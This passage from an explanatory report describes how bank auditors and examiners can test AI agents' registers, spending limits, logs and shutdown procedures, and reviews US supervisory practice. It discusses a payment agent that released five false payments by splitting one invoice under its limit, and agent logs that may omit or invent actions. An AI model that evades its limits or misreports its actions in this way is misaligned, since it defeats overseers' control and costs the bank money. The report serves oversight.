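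The bank should accept incomplete entries during the amnesty. IRS officials took entries with only a name, contacts and a business unit because they preferred partial information to none. GAO found, however, that weak quality checks then left gaps in the inventory. A bank could accept the same three facts on the first day, give the owner 30 days to supply the rest, and cut off the agent's access if the entry is still incomplete. It should also tell staff that the amnesty won't be repeated every year, or they will wait for the next one.

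## How can an auditor or examiner test the register and the logs?

An auditor can test the register by checking its entries against the bank's live systems, and those systems against the register. To test the logs, the auditor can match them to the ledger and ask somebody to reconstruct a past action from them. Random samples measure how often routine controls fail, but they would almost certainly miss the $48,000 fraud, so the auditor also has to search for the kinds of payment that could cause a large loss. US examiners already ask banks about access, limits and shutdown, though a bank can answer most of their questions with a document.

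### What do US examiners ask now?

Examiners from the OCC and the Federal Reserve now raise AI in routine examinations, according to *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, a June 2026 Reuters report in The Daily Record. They ask banks to map where they use AI in higher-risk work such as lending, customer identity checks and sanctions screening. A central concern is whether AI tools can reach or infer data beyond their authorised limits. Examiners also ask who has the authority to intervene and whether the bank can shut a system down. They ask whether subcontractors meet the bank's own standards and whether the bank could leave a supplier after a security breach.

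Reuters relied on three unnamed people. All three described the questions about shutdown and suppliers, but only one said AI comes up in every examination. The Federal Reserve declined to comment and the OCC didn't respond.

The OCC's November framework makes this kind of questioning more formal. It groups 16 components under the headings of purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. The OCC considers it most applicable to generative and agentic AI, which the April guidance on model risk left out. Assurance means evidence that controls keep working, and it includes testing, documentation and internal audit. The OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against the framework, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Many probably will anyway. *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI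 guidance for examiners* (Schroeder, 2026) notes that banks typically comply closely with such guidance.

The Conference of State Bank Supervisors, which represents the state agencies, released a guide for state examiners on 16 September 2026, according to the announcement carried by Targeted News Service. It is for use at state-chartered banks and licensed non-bank firms. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the guide sets out questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use, and that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. That share is by number of banks, not by assets, and most of the largest banks have national charters.

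The guide also covers generative AI that federal model risk guidance leaves out, according to PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026). An agent built on a language model uses generative AI, so a state examiner has good reason to apply the guide to it. PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026) reports that by November the states were making AI part of routine supervision and giving firms more concrete expectations for documenting its use.

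The opinion article in American Banker suggests asking whether the bank could name the individual accountable for every agent running in its critical processes without making a phone call first. A bank with a good register could answer at once, but an auditor would still need to test the answer because it might be wrong.

### A test programme

Auditors already test payments and access rights, and the programme below adapts their methods to agents. It is a suggestion, not a regulatory requirement.

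| Test | Method | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Register to live systems | Pick entries and check the owner, model version, permissions and limits in the systems themselves | People can change an agent without updating the register |
| Live systems to register | Pick logins, connectors and payments entered by software, and look for the agent's entry | The register is incomplete |
| Documented and effective access | Compare the systems in the entry with those the agent can reach in practice | The bank doesn't know what the agent can see or change |
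| Actions above the limit | Send them from the agent's login in a test copy of the systems | The limit doesn't work, or doesn't cover that kind of action |
| Log and ledger | Match each logged payment to a ledger entry, and each ledger entry to the log | The log omits, invents or alters actions |
| Timed reconstruction | Choose one past action and set a deadline for explaining it | Records are missing, or staff can't link them |

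#### Testing the register

An auditor who samples 50 entries from the register and finds them all correct still learns nothing about agents missing from it, such as the refund clerk's. To find that agent, the auditor could pick 50 refunds, ask how each was entered and compare the times with the office software's audit log. The team that runs the register shouldn't supply the list of logins or refunds, because its list could miss the same agents as the register. If the auditor finds missing agents, they can use the overlap between two searches to estimate roughly how many others there are.

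Checking in the other direction finds outdated entries. Suppose the register gives the repair agent a limit of $10,000 but the payment system allows $100,000. The auditor should find the cause of the mismatch before correcting it. A typing mistake is a small matter, but if the payment system accepts new limits without a register reference, more entries will become inaccurate.

The access test needs some judgement. The repair agent's entry omits four systems that the agent can write to. It has to write to two of them, the account ledger and the payment network, to release a payment, so the bank only has to correct the entry. It can write to the other two, the customer records and the card system, because of the old address script, and the bank has to decide whether it should have that access. Sometimes an entry lists a system that the agent can no longer reach, which is less alarming but may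 mean that the whole entry describes an earlier version of the agent.

#### Testing the limits

The tester should send requests straight to the payment system using the agent's login. If the tester instead asks the agent to pay $48,000 and the agent declines, the request never reaches the payment system's limit, so the test doesn't show whether the limit works.

To test a limit of $10,000 per payment, the tester can submit requests for a payment of exactly $10,000, one of $10,000.01, and five of $9,600 for one invoice. If several copies of the agent share a daily limit, the tester should have two of them try to spend the last of it at the same moment. The tester should also try to raise the limit from the agent's login. If the $10,000.01 payment goes through, the limit is broken and engineers have to repair it. If the five smaller payments go through, the limit is working as designed, and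 whoever set it has to reconsider the design. These results are evidence about the live system only if the test system has the same settings, so the auditor should compare the settings first.

The tester can also try the shutdown procedure on the same test copy. They put ten payments in the queue, have the control desk disable the agent's login, and count how many payments still leave. Morrison Foerster's summary of the OCC framework suggests broader tests for more consequential or autonomous uses, covering how the bank would detect a failure, contain it, suspend the agent and keep the work going. An examiner who asks about a kill switch will learn much more from the results of such a test than from the bank's assurance that it has one.

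#### Testing the logs

An auditor can match the log to the ledger without sampling, because software can compare a whole year of payments. Suppose that on one day the agent's log lists 1,874 released payments, while the ledger shows 1,880 debits from the agent's login. At least six payments are missing from the log, and the auditor should start with those. A logged payment with no matching debit often has an innocent explanation, since staff may have cancelled it in the queue or it may have settled after midnight.

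Equal totals don't prove that the records match, because one missing payment and one invented payment cancel out. Even if every record matched, the five false payments would be among them.

For the timed reconstruction, the auditor chooses a payment and someone outside the agent's team explains it from the records, without relying on the agent's own explanation. One working day is a reasonable deadline, because US banks have 36 hours to report a serious breach and a bank that needs a week to explain one payment would probably struggle to meet that limit.

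The auditor learns most by choosing payments that are hard to trace. One could be several years old and made by an agent running on a model version that the supplier has since withdrawn. Another could come from an agent that a supplier runs, which would show whether the bank can get the supplier's logs in time. If the bank passes only because one engineer remembers how the systems fit together, it may fail the same test after that engineer leaves.

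### What does a clean sample prove?

Some questions, such as whether an approver had enough information to decide, require a person to review individual actions. There may be hundreds of thousands of actions, so the auditor checks a random sample and counts the exceptions, meaning actions that break the rule being tested.

If a share p of all actions are exceptions, the chance that n randomly chosen actions include none is:

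(1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1% and n = 299, the chance of a clean sample is 4.95%, and it is lower if the true exception rate is higher. A clean sample of 299 therefore gives the auditor 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. A sample of 298 is slightly too small, because the chance of a clean one would be 5.004%.

| Exception rate to rule out | Clean sample needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
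| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The sample size an auditor needs barely depends on how many actions the agent has taken, provided that number is much larger than the sample. A bank with 50 million payments needs about the same sample as one with 50,000.

To allow one exception at the same confidence, the auditor needs a sample of 473. The auditor should choose between the two plans before sampling. An auditor who stops at 299 if the sample is clean, but continues to 473 after finding one exception, would pass a system with a 1% exception rate about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

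The arithmetic also depends on three choices by the auditor. The auditor should draw the sample from the payment system, because the agent's own log may omit actions. The sampled actions should all come from one version of the agent, because a clean sample from the spring is weak evidence of how the repair agent behaved under the instructions it received in September. The definition of an exception has to include the failure that matters. If it means "a payment above $10,000 without approval", all five false payments count as clean.

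### How can an auditor find rare, large losses?

The larger bank's repair agent handles 2,000 payments a day, or about 500,000 in 250 working days. If the fraud happened there, a random sample of 299 payments would have about a 0.3% chance of including any of the five false ones. The auditor would almost certainly find no exceptions and could correctly report that the exception rate was below 1%.

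One per cent of 500,000 payments a year is still 5,000 payments, which could total $50 million at up to $10,000 each.

Weighting the sample by value helps a little. If the average payment is $2,000, the year's payments come to $1 billion. An auditor who picks 299 of those dollars at random and checks the payments they belong to has about a 1.4% chance of selecting any of the $48,000.

It is much more effective to search all the payments for warning signs. For the repair agent, an auditor could look for:

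- the first payments to any new account
- payments for one invoice that are each below the limit but exceed it together
- requests that the system rejected and the agent then sent again in a different form
- unusual actions in the days after a change to the model, instructions or limits
- approvals that took only a few seconds

The search for split invoices would find all five payments. It would also find legitimate instalment payments, so somebody still has to review the results.

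An auditor can't use those results to estimate an overall error rate, because finding errors in 20 of 100 suspicious payments doesn't mean that 20% of all payments are wrong. Targeted searches also find only the failures somebody thought to look for, while a random sample occasionally includes an unexpected one. Morrison Foerster reports that monitoring under the OCC framework may address average performance as well as rare events that could cause material harm, so the framework allows both random samples and targeted searches.

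### Should banks file their registers with supervisors?

A supervisor can spot an unusual register by comparing those of similar banks, which an examiner who sees only one bank's register can't do. If eight such banks each listed between 100 and 200 agents and a ninth listed six, the supervisor would know to examine the ninth bank first.

The stronger argument for filing is that many banks depend on the same few model providers. Suppose 30 banks run payment agents on the same model, and an update makes the model misread a common type of invoice. All 30 could start sending money to the wrong accounts on the same morning, although each bank's register would look ordinary. In the EU, DORA's registers of contracts would show the shared supplier, but not which agents use the updated model or how much money those agents can release.

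The objection about burden is the weakest one if a bank already keeps a good register, because sending a copy takes little work. Keeping the copy current takes more, since the bank would have to send an update every time an agent changed.

Confidentiality and security are stronger objections. A full register would show which agents read emails from outsiders, which of those can release money, and how much they can release without approval. A thief who read the repair agent's entry would learn that it had a limit per payment but none per invoice. One successful attack on the supervisor could expose every bank's agents.

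Insurance regulators in some US states planned to pilot a common AI evaluation tool in examinations and financial analysis from January to September 2026, according to their national association, NAIC (2026). One part of the tool quantifies an insurer's use of AI, and the answers may influence which companies regulators examine and how broadly, according to Mondaq's *What to do if you receive a NAIC AI systems evaluation tool*. Regulators use the tool to request information during supervision, rather than to keep a standing register.

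Comparison is difficult in the pilot because states could adapt the questions to their own needs, and because another part of the tool relies on each company's view of which systems are high-risk. Regulators may ask how the company reached that view. NAIC also tells regulators to cite the relevant confidentiality protections when they ask for documents, which suggests it expects insurers to worry about disclosure.

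Banks could reasonably file a summary with their supervisor and keep the full register for inspection. The summary could give the number of agents that can change the bank's systems, the business functions they serve, their model providers and versions, and a broad range for the total they may release in a day. The supervisor could then spot outliers and see where banks depend on the same model providers, while a thief would learn little about how to exploit any one agent. The numbers would be comparable only if every bank counted agents the same way, which conflicts with the flexibility over scope that the industry requested from the Financial Stability Board.

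### Do supervisors have the people and tools?

Bank examinations can take a team of up to a dozen people six to twelve weeks, according to the Systemic Risk Centre (2025). If the six tests took two days per agent, testing all of BNY's roughly 140 digital employees would take one examiner 280 working days. A team of 12 working on nothing else would need nearly five weeks. Examiners therefore have to test a few agents themselves and rely on internal audit for the rest. They can check the auditors' work by repeating some of the tests and comparing results.

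Skills are another constraint. In a December 2025 study of 148 financial supervisors, 56% reported limited capacity to supervise technology-driven innovation, and 54% said they couldn't adequately assess or oversee AI tools and models. Fernández, Charnay and colleagues cite these figures in a report for S&P Global. One of the organisations behind the report owns a platform for government technology, so it benefits if supervisors decide they need more of that technology. Still, the supervisors had little reason to exaggerate their own weaknesses.

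Supervisors have also been slower than banks to use AI themselves. Only 2% of supervisors had generative AI in sustained use, while 30% of financial institutions reported full deployment. Figures on supervisors' use of agents conflict. Fernández and colleagues found only a handful testing them on low-risk work, but they mention a Cambridge study in which around 28% reported at least a pilot. Differences in what each study counted as an agent may explain much of the gap.

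One central bank uses an internal agent to identify high-risk areas at the firms it supervises and suggest next steps for human analysts. This has cut the time for a review from a week to less than a day. A similar tool could search a bank's register for agents that can both change account details and release money, provided a person checked the results.

Project Noor, run by the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, aims to give supervisors methods for interpreting how banks' AI models work internally. These methods should help more with credit scoring models than with payment agents, which often run on rented models. The repair agent's $10,000 limit is also enforced outside the model. To test it, an examiner needs a login, a test copy of the payment system and someone who can interpret the result.
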